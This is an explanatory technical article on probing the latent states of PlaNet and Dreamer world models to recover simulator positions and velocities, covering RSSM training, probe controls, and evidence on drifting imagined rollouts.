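# Recovering simulator state from the latent states of PlaNet and Dreamer agents

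## Recurrent state-space models, simulator state and probes

PlaNet and its successors, DreamerV1, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google and the University of Toronto published them between 2019 and 2023. Each agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts from past observations and actions what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get. The agent uses these predictions to choose or practise its actions, so it needs much less trial and error in the environment. The model represents its predictions as latent states rather than pictures. These states are vectors of a few hundred to more than ten thousand numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning.

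The agents train in simulators, such as the robot bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite, Atari games or Minecraft, which keep exact records of positions, velocities, item counts and hidden counters. Researchers can use these records to measure how much of the simulator state a small network recovers from the latent state. This measurement is useful for oversight because the agent plans in unlabelled vectors that people can't read. If a small network turns the predicted vectors into joint angles and speeds, a person can check what the agent expects before it happens. The measurement is also useful because what an agent's model has learned can't be judged from its score alone. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found agents that earned high rewards although their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps.

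Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the hidden state of the environment from the internal state that an agent updates after each observation and passes to its policy, which picks actions. The two can be the same when an observation reveals everything about the environment. Because a camera image shows only part of the environment, the agent has to build its internal state from a history of images, and experiments are needed to determine how closely that state matches the simulator's.

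### How the model computes its latent state

All four agents use the same kind of world model, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced with PlaNet. Its latent state has a deterministic part *h* and a stochastic part *z*. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward. One step then runs as follows:

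$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deterministic state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{reconstruction decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

A recurrent network $f$ computes $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the action just chosen, before the model receives the new image. A convolutional network then encodes the image, and another network combines the encoding with $h_t$ to produce a probability distribution, the posterior, from which the model samples $z_t$. A separate network predicts the same distribution from $h_t$ alone, and this prediction is called the prior. The decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and the reward head uses both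 to predict the reward. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 add a head that predicts whether the episode continues.

In an imagined rollout, no new images arrive, so the model samples from the prior at every step and feeds that sample to the recurrent network instead of a posterior sample. The decoder is unnecessary here because the reward head and the policy take the latent state as input.

Of the five lines, only the posterior takes the current observation as an input (the decoder's $\hat o_t$ is an output). Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet so that everything the model takes from an observation must pass through the sampling of $z_t$, since otherwise the network could copy its input straight to the reconstruction. $h_t$ therefore depends on observations only up to $o_{t-1}$ and on actions only up to $a_{t-1}$. If a network reads the cart's current position out of $h_t$, it is reading a forecast.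 But $z_t$ can carry old information as well as new, because the posterior also takes $h_t$ as an input, so finding a velocity in $z_t$ does not mean that the model got it from the latest frame.

Hafner and colleagues give the latent state both a deterministic and a stochastic part. According to them, a purely stochastic state makes it hard to remember anything over many steps because each step adds fresh noise, while a purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures and has errors that the planner easily exploits. In their experiments, both parts helped on all six control tasks, and PlaNet did not learn without the stochastic part.

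### The loss

Training minimises, over sequences of stored experience,

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big].
$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. PlaNet models pixels with a unit-variance Gaussian, so this loss is the squared difference between the real image and its reconstruction, up to a constant. The second term is the same kind of loss for the reward, which is a single number. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight relative to the other terms.

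For a variable with discrete classes, the divergence is $\sum_k q_k \ln (q_k / p_k)$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a variable has 32 classes and, given the image, the posterior assigns probability 1 to one of them. If the prior spread its probability evenly, the divergence is $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats. If the prior already gave that class a probability of 0.9, it is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ nats. Encoding information that $h_t$ already predicts therefore adds little to the loss, while encoding surprising information adds much more and is worthwhile only if it reduces the other losses by more than that amount.

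Reconstructing the current image requires only positions, because no pixel depends on how fast the cart is moving (motion blur aside). But a model that doesn't store the velocity can't predict where the cart will be in the next frame, so its prior is less accurate and the KL term rises. The pressure to store velocities therefore comes mostly from predicting the next $z$.

### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

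The equations above stayed nearly the same over four generations, but the sizes and the treatment of the KL term changed. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's world model for DreamerV1 but changed how the agent chooses actions. At every step, PlaNet searches by sampling 1,000 action sequences, keeping the 100 with the highest predicted reward and sampling again around those, and it repeats this ten times. DreamerV1 trains a policy on imagined rollouts and applies it at run time without searching. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) then made the stochastic state categorical for DreamerV2, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) scaled the model up and fixed one set of hyperparameters for all tasks.

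| | PlaNet | DreamerV1 | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic state *z* | 30 Gaussian variables | 30 Gaussian variables | 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each | categorical variables with 16 to 96 classes each, depending on model size |
| Deterministic state *h* | 200 recurrent units | PlaNet's design | 600 recurrent units | 1,024 to 12,288 recurrent units, depending on model size |
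| KL term | weight 1, inactive below 3 nats | weight 1, inactive below 3 nats | weight 0.1 (Atari) or 1 (continuous control), balanced 0.8 to 0.2 | weight 1 towards the prior and 0.1 towards the posterior, each inactive below 1 nat |
| Decoder redraws | images | images | images | images and vector inputs |
| Length of imagined rollouts | 12 steps | 15 steps | 15 steps | 15 steps |

DreamerV2's sampled *z*, joined into one vector, has 1,024 entries, of which exactly 32 are ones and the rest zeros. It can take $32^{32}$ values, so one frame can add at most 160 bits to the latent state. A continuous quantity like an angle has to be encoded in these binary entries or in the real-valued *h*. Switching from Gaussian to categorical variables raised scores on 42 of 55 Atari games and lowered them on 8. Hafner and colleagues write that they do not know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a categorical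 prior can match a mixture of several distinct outcomes, which a single Gaussian cannot.

KL balancing deals with a conflict inside the KL term. The term trains the prior towards the posterior, which is what a model that has to imagine needs, but it also pulls the posterior towards the prior, and early in training the prior is poor. DreamerV2 computes the divergence twice and blocks a different gradient each time:

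$$
\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.8,
$$

where sg (stop-gradient) means that the optimiser treats the enclosed distribution as fixed. The prior thus moves four times as strongly as the posterior. DreamerV3 widens the ratio to ten and brings back a threshold from PlaNet: once a divergence is below 1 nat, it stops producing gradients and the other losses take over. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical one, so that no probability reaches zero. All of this bears on what the latent state can hold. A strong pull on the posterior strips out detail that is hard to predict, which helps in cluttered 3D scenes, and Hafner and colleagues note that games in which single pixels matter need a weak one.

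### Which simulator variables the latent state could hold

We need to know whether a latent state could contain a variable before asking whether it does. Some variables, such as the position of a cart or the angle of a pole, are visible in the current frame, so an encoder without memory can supply them.

Other state variables, of which velocity is the standard example, can be recovered only from history. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) uses a DreamerV3 world model trained on pendulum video, where each frame shows the angle but the model has to infer the angular velocity from the sequence. The position of an object out of view also depends on history. In PlaNet's cart-and-pole task, the camera is fixed and the cart can move out of the frame, after which the model can infer its position only from memory and the actions taken since.

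Finally, the observations so far do not determine some variables, such as the mass of a block the agent has not touched or the outcome of a random draw with no visible effect yet. No model can recover these. The best it can do is form a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values given the history. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, treats the latent states of the Dreamer agents as approximations to such a belief. Kim also recalls the standard result that an exact belief, together with known rules for how the environment behaves, is enough to predict future observations and to compute the best achievable value.

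These distinctions translate into a ceiling on any measured score. If $s$ is the variable, the largest share of its variance that a prediction from the history can explain is

$$
R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid \text{history})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.
$$

The ceiling is close to 1 for a clearly visible position, because almost no variance remains, and 0 for a hidden coin flip that has affected nothing, so a score of 0 there doesn't count against the model. Many variables fall in between, and their ceilings can change during an episode. For example, the block's mass becomes recoverable once the agent pushes it and sees how it slides. Kim says that people evaluating world models often mistake a good score on visible content for evidence of state estimation, and he proposes tests with occlusion, delayed cues and returns to earlier places instead.

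### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a small network trained to predict one simulator variable from the latent states of a frozen world model, whose weights no longer change. Hafner and colleagues already trained such probes on PlaNet to predict positions, velocities and rewards.

The simplest probe is linear, a weighted sum of latent coordinates. Collect $N$ latent states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the matching values of the simulator variable in a vector $y$, and subtract the means from both. Ridge regression chooses the weights

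$$
w = \arg\min_w \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,
$$

where $\lambda > 0$ penalises large weights and the experimenter sets it on data that the fit has not used. The penalty matters for these models in particular. DreamerV2's latent state has 600 + 1,024 = 1,624 coordinates, and with fewer samples than coordinates an unpenalised fit can usually match any target exactly, noise included. The categorical part also makes $X^\top X$ singular, because the 32 entries of each variable always add up to one, and without $\lambda$ the inverse would not exist.

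A nonlinear probe has hidden layers between the latent state and the prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and train a separate probe for each variable.

The usual score is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the mean $\bar y$:

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.
$$

If five true positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, their mean is 2 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. A probe that predicts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 makes three errors of half a metre, so the numerator is 0.75 and $R^2 = 0.925$. A probe whose predictions are all one metre too high scores 0.5, although they correlate perfectly with the true positions. $R^2$ can also be negative, and a probe that predicts the positions in reverse order (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) scores −3.

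$R^2$ also depends on how much the variable varies in the test data. If the five positions had been 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the denominator would be 0.1, and the same half-metre errors would give an $R^2$ of −6.5. A skilled agent that holds a pole upright produces data with similarly little variation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore collect their test episodes with random actions that cover many states, and report both the average error in physical units and a relative score.

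A linear probe can fail even when the latent state contains all the information needed. Suppose the latent state stores a pendulum's angle $\theta$ as $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, and $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between −180° and 180°. The best linear prediction is $\hat\theta = 2\sin\theta$ in radians, with zero weight on the cosine. It explains a variance of 2 out of a total of $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$, so $R^2 = 6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$. At 90° it predicts about 115°, but at 170° it predicts about 20°. A nonlinear probe can learn to convert the sine and cosine back into an angle and reach an $R^2$ close to 1, although the jump from 180° to −180° remains difficult. A linear probe also does well if it is trained to predict $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ instead of $\theta$, or if the data are restricted to angles within 20° of upright, where the sine is nearly linear. A low linear score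 may therefore be due more to the choice of target than to the model.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reproduced this failure under controlled conditions on the cart-and-pole task. They passed the true simulator state through an invertible nonlinear mixing, which loses no information, and then tried to decode the state from the output. Linear probes did poorly from the start, while nonlinear probes stayed at $R^2 = 1$. Real latent states are probably more like the mixed output than the original simulator state. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* describes DreamerV3's latent state for the pendulum as an unknown nonlinear encoding of angle and angular velocity.

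A high linear probe score is a stronger finding than a high nonlinear one because it shows that a single linear layer can read the variable from the latent state. A high nonlinear score shows that the information is present, but the probe may have computed part of the variable. Neither score shows that the agent's policy uses the variable. Testing that requires changing the latent state and observing the agent's behaviour.

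Both kinds of score also depend on which latent states the probe reads. In another constructed case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding perfect but added noise to the transitions the planner uses. Probes on the encoded states still scored $R^2 = 1$ while the reward fell. Testing a model's forecasts requires applying the probe to imagined rollouts and comparing its outputs with the simulator's states under the same actions.

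### Controls

A score on its own says little, and the comparisons that give it meaning each rule out a different cheap explanation.

An $R^2$ of zero means that a probe does no better than always guessing the mean. For counts and categories, the equivalent baseline is to always guess the most frequent value, which can be highly accurate. If an inventory slot is empty in 95% of frames, always guessing "empty" is 95% accurate.

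In the shuffled-target control, the experimenter trains the same probe on the same latent states but pairs them with simulator values from the wrong moments. Any remaining accuracy comes from the distribution of the variable or from the probe memorising its training data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report probe error as a percentage of the error in this control, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than with shuffled targets.

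The untrained baseline has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. Random networks preserve much of the information in their input, so a nonlinear probe can often recover a position from them. Only probe performance above this baseline reflects what the world model has learned.

A memoryless encoder sees only the current frame. If a probe reads a variable equally well from the encoder's output and from the latent state, the score gives no evidence that the RSSM's memory contributes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran a similar test on TD-MPC2 and LeWM, two other latent world models, which normally receive the last three frames. With three frames, the probes' velocity errors on the cart-and-pole task were 11% and 10% of the error of a control with shuffled answers. With one frame, they rose to about 130% for both models, worse than the control, as expected if velocity can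 be recovered only from history.

The split between training and test data has to follow whole episodes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if single frames are assigned at random, almost every test frame will closely match a training frame, and the probe can score well by memorising the training frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train on 80% of the episodes and test on the rest. Splitting by frame would be worse in environments that generate a new map for each episode, since a probe could memorise the maps.

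### Probes, prediction heads and the reconstruction decoder

A probe and a prediction head can have the same architecture, a few layers that map the latent state to a number. A head trains together with the world model, and its gradients change the latent state so that the variable becomes easy to predict. A probe's gradients update only its own weights. An accurate probe therefore shows that the latent state encodes a variable the world model wasn't explicitly trained to predict, while an accurate head shows that training can put the variable there.

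Blocking a head's gradients from reaching the latent state turns the head into a probe. Hafner and colleagues did this with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games to see which losses the agent needs. When they blocked the reward head's gradients, scores fell on 22 games, rose on 15 and stayed level on 18. The latent state evidently still held most of the information needed to predict reward. Blocking the image decoder's gradients lowered scores on 51 games, so image reconstruction is mostly responsible for what a probe finds in these models.

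The reconstruction decoder is also a prediction head, and its target is the observation. In DreamerV3, the decoder reconstructs vector inputs as well as images. In Minecraft, these inputs include the agent's health and item counts, so a probe that recovers those numbers from the latent state is recovering information the model was explicitly trained to reconstruct.

A person could also look at the decoder's pictures, which may be enough to check visible positions. But a picture doesn't show velocities or anything behind a wall. It can also look right while missing small but important objects, because the loss is summed over pixels and large areas dominate it. In the Atari game Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did unusually badly, the ball takes up a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction provided too weak a training signal for the model to represent it. A probe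 for the ball's position would test that suspicion directly.

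## PlaNet and later models on DeepMind Control: decoding a body's state from imagined rollouts

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated bodies, including a cart with a pole, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. Its physics engine records the position and velocity of every joint. These make up nearly all of a body's mechanical state, because together with the motor commands they determine how the body moves next. Instead of these measurements, PlaNet receives rewards and camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values each. It compresses the history of images into a latent state of 230 numbers. Hafner (2019) wrote in *Introducing PlaNet* that this compression lets the agent learn abstract quantities such as the positions and velocities of objects. A short appendix to the PlaNet paper, "State Diagnostics", checks that idea against the simulator's records.

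### Probes on PlaNet's imagined rollouts

Hafner and colleagues froze the world model of a trained PlaNet agent and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the true positions, velocities and reward from its latent states. They then applied the probes to imagined rollouts. The model receives no images during these rollouts, so a probe can only get a later position right if the model has predicted how the body moves. Hafner and colleagues concluded that the latent state contains most of the information about the underlying system, and that the model predicts this information accurately beyond the planning horizon.

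The planner looks 12 steps ahead, but the simulated time per step varies by task because the environment repeats each chosen action several times, and the number of repeats depends on the task. For each task, the code that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues released with PlaNet gives the number of repeats and lists the simulator variables along with the reward.

| Task | Simulator variables | Repeats per action | 12-step horizon in simulator steps |
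|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (balance, swing-up) | position, velocity | 8 | 96 |
| Cheetah run | position, velocity | 4 | 48 |
| Ball in cup | position, velocity | 4 | 48 |
| Reacher | position, velocity, vector to the target | 4 | 48 |
| Finger spin | position, velocity, touch | 2 | 24 |
| Walker walk | height, orientations, velocity | 2 | 24 |

An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, so the planner looks ahead about a tenth of an episode with the cart and pole but only a fortieth with the walker. PlaNet doesn't need long forecasts. When Hafner and colleagues ran the planner on the cheetah with the true simulator instead of the learned model, a horizon of about eight steps worked best. Six steps were too few, and much longer horizons lowered the score because the planner had too many possible action sequences to search.

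The loss described earlier doesn't train long forecasts directly, since its KL term compares the posterior with a prior computed one step ahead. Perfect one-step predictions would add up to perfect long ones, but a model of limited capacity makes errors, and the best one-step model need not be the best ten-step model. Hafner and colleagues therefore developed latent overshooting, which replaces the KL term with an average over forecasts of different lengths:

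$$
\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\beta_d\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})\,\|\,p_d(z_t\mid o_{\le t-d},a_{<t})\big).
$$

Here $p_d$ is the model's prediction of $z_t$ after $d$ steps without images, and $\beta_d$ is the weight given to that distance. With $D=1$ this is the ordinary KL term. For longer distances they blocked the gradient to the posterior, so that training moves the forecasts towards what the model infers from real images rather than the reverse. An earlier version of the paper reports that planning failed on the walker and ball-in-cup tasks without this loss. With it, the model produced pixel-accurate images of the cheetah for 50 steps, or 200 simulator steps at the repeat rate in the table.

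The same version of the paper compares PlaNet's scores with those of its planner running on the true simulator. After 2,000 training episodes, PlaNet averaged 650 on the cheetah task, against 656 with the simulator. The figures were 831 and 850 for the cart-and-pole swing-up, and 890 and 994 for the walker. On the first two tasks, planning with the learned model worked almost as well as planning with exact physics. These scores are only indirect evidence about body state, because the planner chooses actions from predicted rewards alone. The cheetah's reward depends only on its forward speed, so a model could predict that reward well and still be wrong about the position of a leg.

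### Comparisons missing from the state diagnostics

Hafner and colleagues present the probe results as curves, without an R² or an average error for each variable, so "most information" is a judgement by eye. They don't report whether velocities are harder to recover than positions, as they were in later tests of DreamerV3. They also don't give separate results for the frames in which the cart has left the picture, which would have tested memory directly.

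There is no linear probe either, so the curves don't show whether a weighted sum of the latent coordinates is enough to recover a joint angle.

The missing controls matter more, because a rollout could look accurate simply because the body's movement is repetitive. A running cheetah makes nearly the same stride over and over, so a model that replayed an average stride from the right starting point could look accurate for many steps without predicting anything specific to the current situation. Comparison with an average-stride baseline, or a test in which the cheetah stumbles, would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from the particular starting state and actions.

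The probes also read *h* and *z* together. In an imagined rollout, separating them would tell us less than one might expect, because the model samples $\hat z_t$ from a distribution that depends only on $h_t$. Once $h_t$ is known, the sample adds noise but no further information about the true state $s_t$:

$$
I(s_t;\, h_t, \hat z_t) = I(s_t;\, h_t),
$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Whatever a probe recovers from the full imagined latent state is already in *h*, although a small probe may find it easier to read in *z*. A split would be more revealing for latent states that the model infers from real images, since there *z* contains the current observation and *h* doesn't.

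### Planning with only one part of the latent state

The paper bases its claims about PlaNet's deterministic and stochastic parts on scores rather than probes. To test whether PlaNet needs both, Hafner and colleagues also trained it with a purely deterministic recurrent network and with a purely stochastic state-space model, using four random seeds for each design, and found that it does. They suggest that the stochastic part helps because the agent can't see the whole starting state, so even a deterministic simulator looks random to it. The noise might also make the planner favour action sequences that still work when something goes slightly wrong.

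The versions of the paper differ on which part matters more. The final one reports that the agent does not learn without the stochastic part, while an earlier one reports this of the deterministic part. In the earlier comparison, the deterministic network also lacked latent overshooting, which needs a distribution over latent states. The instructions in Hafner and colleagues' code produce the deterministic variant by using the means of the distributions and setting the weight of the KL term to zero. In the one-step loss, only the KL term trains the prior, which the planner uses for every imagined step. Unless another loss trained the prior, this variant may have failed because it had no training signal for the prior rather than because it lacked randomness.

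The experiment is decent evidence that PlaNet plans better with both parts than with either alone. It's weaker evidence about which part matters more, and it doesn't show which part contains a joint's position or speed.

### A body-state decoder in Dreamer models

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the imagined body and the simulated one, which PlaNet's curves show but don't quantify. They trained Dreamer-style agents on four DeepMind Control tasks (cart-and-pole swing-up, cheetah run, hopper hop and walker run), with five training runs per task and a million environment steps per run. Half of the agents had a Gaussian RSSM of PlaNet's size. The others had DreamerV2's categorical variables, but not its larger networks. Apart from KL balancing, Berger and colleagues left out the other changes that came with DreamerV2 and V3. This isolates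 the effect of the categorical variables, but the experiment doesn't test DreamerV3 as published.

To read the body's state, they added a decoder with three layers of 300 units. It predicts what they call the proprioceptive state, which describes the body's posture and motion but leaves out its horizontal position. The decoder represents each angle $\theta$ by two outputs, $y_1$ for $\sin\theta$ and $y_2$ for $\cos\theta$, which avoids the jump in the angle's value at 180°. The angle is then recovered as $\operatorname{arctan2}(y_1, y_2)$.

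The decoder is a prediction head rather than a probe, so its accuracy can't show that a Dreamer model would encode joint angles without being trained to. PlaNet's frozen model is better evidence on that question. This is less of a problem for studying forecasts because explicitly training a model to represent the body should, if anything, help it track the body.

Berger and colleagues compared agents with and without the decoder over five runs each. Adding it hardly changed the agents' returns on any of the four tasks, with either kind of RSSM. On these tasks, at least, a developer could add a readable display of the body's state with almost no loss in performance. The decoder may still have changed the latent states, even though the returns were similar.

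### The gap between imagined and simulated bodies

Berger and colleagues compared two kinds of rollout. In the first, the model receives an image at every step and predicts one step ahead from the latent state it has inferred. The second is an imagined rollout of 50 steps, in which the policy chooses each action from the imagined state. DreamerV1 also trains its policy on imagined rollouts, but these are only 15 steps long. Each action lasts two simulator steps, so the 50-step rollout covers 100 simulator steps, about twice PlaNet's planning horizon for the cheetah.

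They then put the simulator into the starting state and executed the same sequence of actions. The error at step $t$ is the mean absolute difference between the decoded and the simulated body positions,

$$
\Delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat s_{t,i} - s_{t,i}\right|,
$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ position variables. Joints that are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians would give an error of 0.2. Velocities don't enter this measure, so it can't show whether they drift sooner than positions.

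The starting states also mattered. Berger and colleagues used an ensemble of five extra networks to predict the model's next latent state, and took strong disagreement among them as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. For each task and training run, they picked the ten candidate states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, then ran ten rollouts from each state, giving 500 rollouts per setting across the five training runs.

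The Gaussian and categorical models behaved similarly. While they received images, the decoded body state stayed close to the simulated one from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, the error was large at first but shrank as new images corrected the latent state. In imagined rollouts, the error grew with every step from both familiar and unfamiliar starts.

The growing error probably comes mostly from the forecast, rather than from the decoder misreading imagined states because it never saw them in training. The decoder is accurate on one-step predictions, and in the example rollouts that Berger and colleagues show, its output largely agrees with the pictures from the image decoder. When the imagined body departs from the simulated one, both decoders show roughly the same wrong posture.

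### Attractors in the latent state

When Hafner and colleagues designed the RSSM, they worried that a purely stochastic model would sample an unusual state, move from there to states it had never trained on, and diverge. Berger and colleagues found a different failure in the finished design. Its imagined rollouts returned to familiar regions even when the real body would have done something else. They call these regions attractors, after the term for a set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points.

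To visualize the movement, they joined *h* with the mean of *z* (or its most likely classes, in the categorical model) and projected the result onto the two directions in which the data vary most. They drew the average one-step movement in each part of this plane as an arrow and plotted single rollouts on top. On the cheetah task, a rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main flow of arrows. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble model that works directly on the body's positions and velocities in a similar environment, HalfCheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and its predictions were visibly wrong.

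The other three tasks gave similar pictures with both kinds of RSSM, but this is the least secure part of the paper. A plane shows only a small part of a space with at least 230 dimensions, so two paths that meet in the picture may be far apart in the full space. Berger and colleagues also used only the best training run per task and chose to display rollouts with extreme uncertainty. They describe the patterns as observations, not definitive findings, and leave a formal account of the attractors to later work.

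If the attractors are real, they make a decoded rollout harder to judge. After a cheetah stumbles, the imagined rollout might return it to its normal stride within a few steps, while the same motor commands leave the simulated cheetah on its back. The decoded joint angles would still look like an ordinary run. PlaNet's curves also needed a stumbling cheetah or an average-stride baseline because, during steady running, a drift towards the usual stride looks like an accurate forecast.

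### Low uncertainty and optimistic rewards

Developers commonly use ensemble disagreement to decide how far to trust an imagined rollout. This is reasonable for models that work directly on positions and velocities, because the disagreement tends to rise as a rollout goes wrong. But in the RSSMs, disagreement stayed low and flat from familiar starts while the position error grew. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the error grew.

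The ensemble estimates only whether the model can predict what follows from the *current* imagined state, which is narrower than what a user cares about. Once a rollout has reached a familiar region, the model can make that prediction, and the five networks agree. They can't detect that the real body never got there. Some of the initial fall in disagreement may also be a selection effect, since Berger and colleagues chose these starts for their extreme disagreement and the next states would probably be less extreme anyway. That can't explain the familiar starts, where the error grew with no warning from the ensemble.

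The predicted rewards also drifted. Berger and colleagues compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions, over 5,000 rollouts per setting. One-step predictions were accurate, but those in imagined rollouts were systematically too high. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the familiar regions consist largely of successful behaviour, at least on tasks that give reward at nearly every step, so a rollout that drifts towards them drifts towards high reward. An agent that trains on such rollouts may come to overestimate the value of what it already does. The bias should be smaller over the 15 steps that DreamerV1 imagines in training than over 50, because less error accumulates.

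Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent transitions. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it. They trained their own models only on one-step predictions. Latent overshooting, which penalises exactly the mismatch between a long forecast and the state inferred from later images, seems an obvious follow-up that they did not try.

### Which PlaNet conclusion survives

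The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Nothing in *Biased Dreams* counts against PlaNet's first conclusion, that the latent state contains most of the body's positions and velocities. The accurate decoding from image-corrected states supports it for positions. The support is limited because training that decoder also shaped the latent state, and PlaNet's frozen probes had no controls.

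The second conclusion, that the model predicts this information accurately beyond the planning horizon, holds for a limited number of steps at best. PlaNet's 12-step horizon on the cheetah corresponds to 24 steps in the later experiment, and Berger and colleagues name no step at which a forecast stops being usable. Their results don't contradict a claim about the first few dozen simulator steps, and PlaNet's scores suggest that its forecasts were good enough over that range. But accuracy somewhat past the horizon doesn't justify trusting the decoded body much further out, where it can be wrong even if its posture is plausible or the uncertainty estimate is low. In these experiments, a new image did pull even badly wrong latent states back towards the simulator's state.

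## DreamerV3 on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher: accurate positions, weaker velocities

Neither of the experiments on imagined bodies gave separate figures for velocities. PlaNet's curves had no average errors, and Berger and colleagues scored only positions. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reported velocities separately for DreamerV3 on three small tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Their probes recovered positions almost perfectly from the latent state and velocities somewhat less well. The agents earned high rewards, but their imagined rollouts were much worse than the probe results would suggest.

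### Images or exact states as input

In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it. CartPole is the same problem with the pole on a moving cart, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a small target. Three numbers are enough to describe the simulator state in Pendulum, five in CartPole and six in Reacher. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose such simple tasks because a model that can't learn accurate dynamics here is unlikely to learn them for a more complicated body.

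For each task, the study trained DreamerV3 models on 64 by 64 pixel images and others on the simulator state, including velocities. It used four models of each kind, with different random seeds. The state-input models don't have to infer the state from images, so their remaining errors come from learning how it changes. For comparison, the study also covers TD-MPC2, which has no image decoder, and LeWM, which learns with neither a decoder nor rewards.

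For each task, the test data consist of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The forces are random but vary smoothly, with occasional strong bursts. A CartPole step lasts 0.02 seconds, so an episode lasts two seconds.

DreamerV3's latent state has 1,536 coordinates in these experiments, 512 from *h* and 1,024 from *z*. For *z*, the probes received the posterior's class probabilities, while DreamerV3 normally passes sampled classes to its policy. A probability of 0.7 can encode a position between two classes, but a single sample selects only one class. The probes may therefore recover slightly finer detail than the policy receives at any one step.

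Each variable had its own nonlinear probe, with angles again split into a sine and a cosine.

### Probe errors for positions and velocities

Errors are percentages of the shuffled-target control's error, which is only slightly lower than the error from always predicting an average value. The control network here takes the true simulator state as input instead of a latent state, so all the world models share the same control and their percentages are comparable.

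Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, and were similar whether a model had trained on images or states. Velocity errors were between 3% and 22%, and were consistently much lower for models trained on states. On CartPole, DreamerV3's velocity error was 2.3% with state input and 9.5% with images.

These errors are small. If a probe's errors have roughly the same shape of distribution as the variable itself, an error of $\varepsilon$ times the control's corresponds to

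$$
R^2 \approx 1-\varepsilon^2 .
$$

By this rough conversion, DreamerV3's 9.5% error corresponds to an R² of about 0.99, and even a 22% error corresponds to about 0.95. The true values are probably lower, because R² gives large errors more weight. If the pole's angle is spread evenly over the circle, a fixed guess is wrong by 90° on average, so a 1% error is about 0.9° and a 7% error is about 6°. DreamerV3's latent state clearly contains velocities, though they are less precise than positions.

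The training loss is a plausible reason for the weaker velocities. The model learns to store velocity mostly because it helps predict the next *z*, but small velocity errors hardly affect that prediction. If the model puts the cart's speed 0.1 metres per second too high, its predicted position is off by 2 millimetres one step later. In an image that shows four metres of track across 64 pixels, each pixel covers about six centimetres. The error only becomes visible after many steps, but DreamerV3's loss compares forecasts with images just one step ahead.

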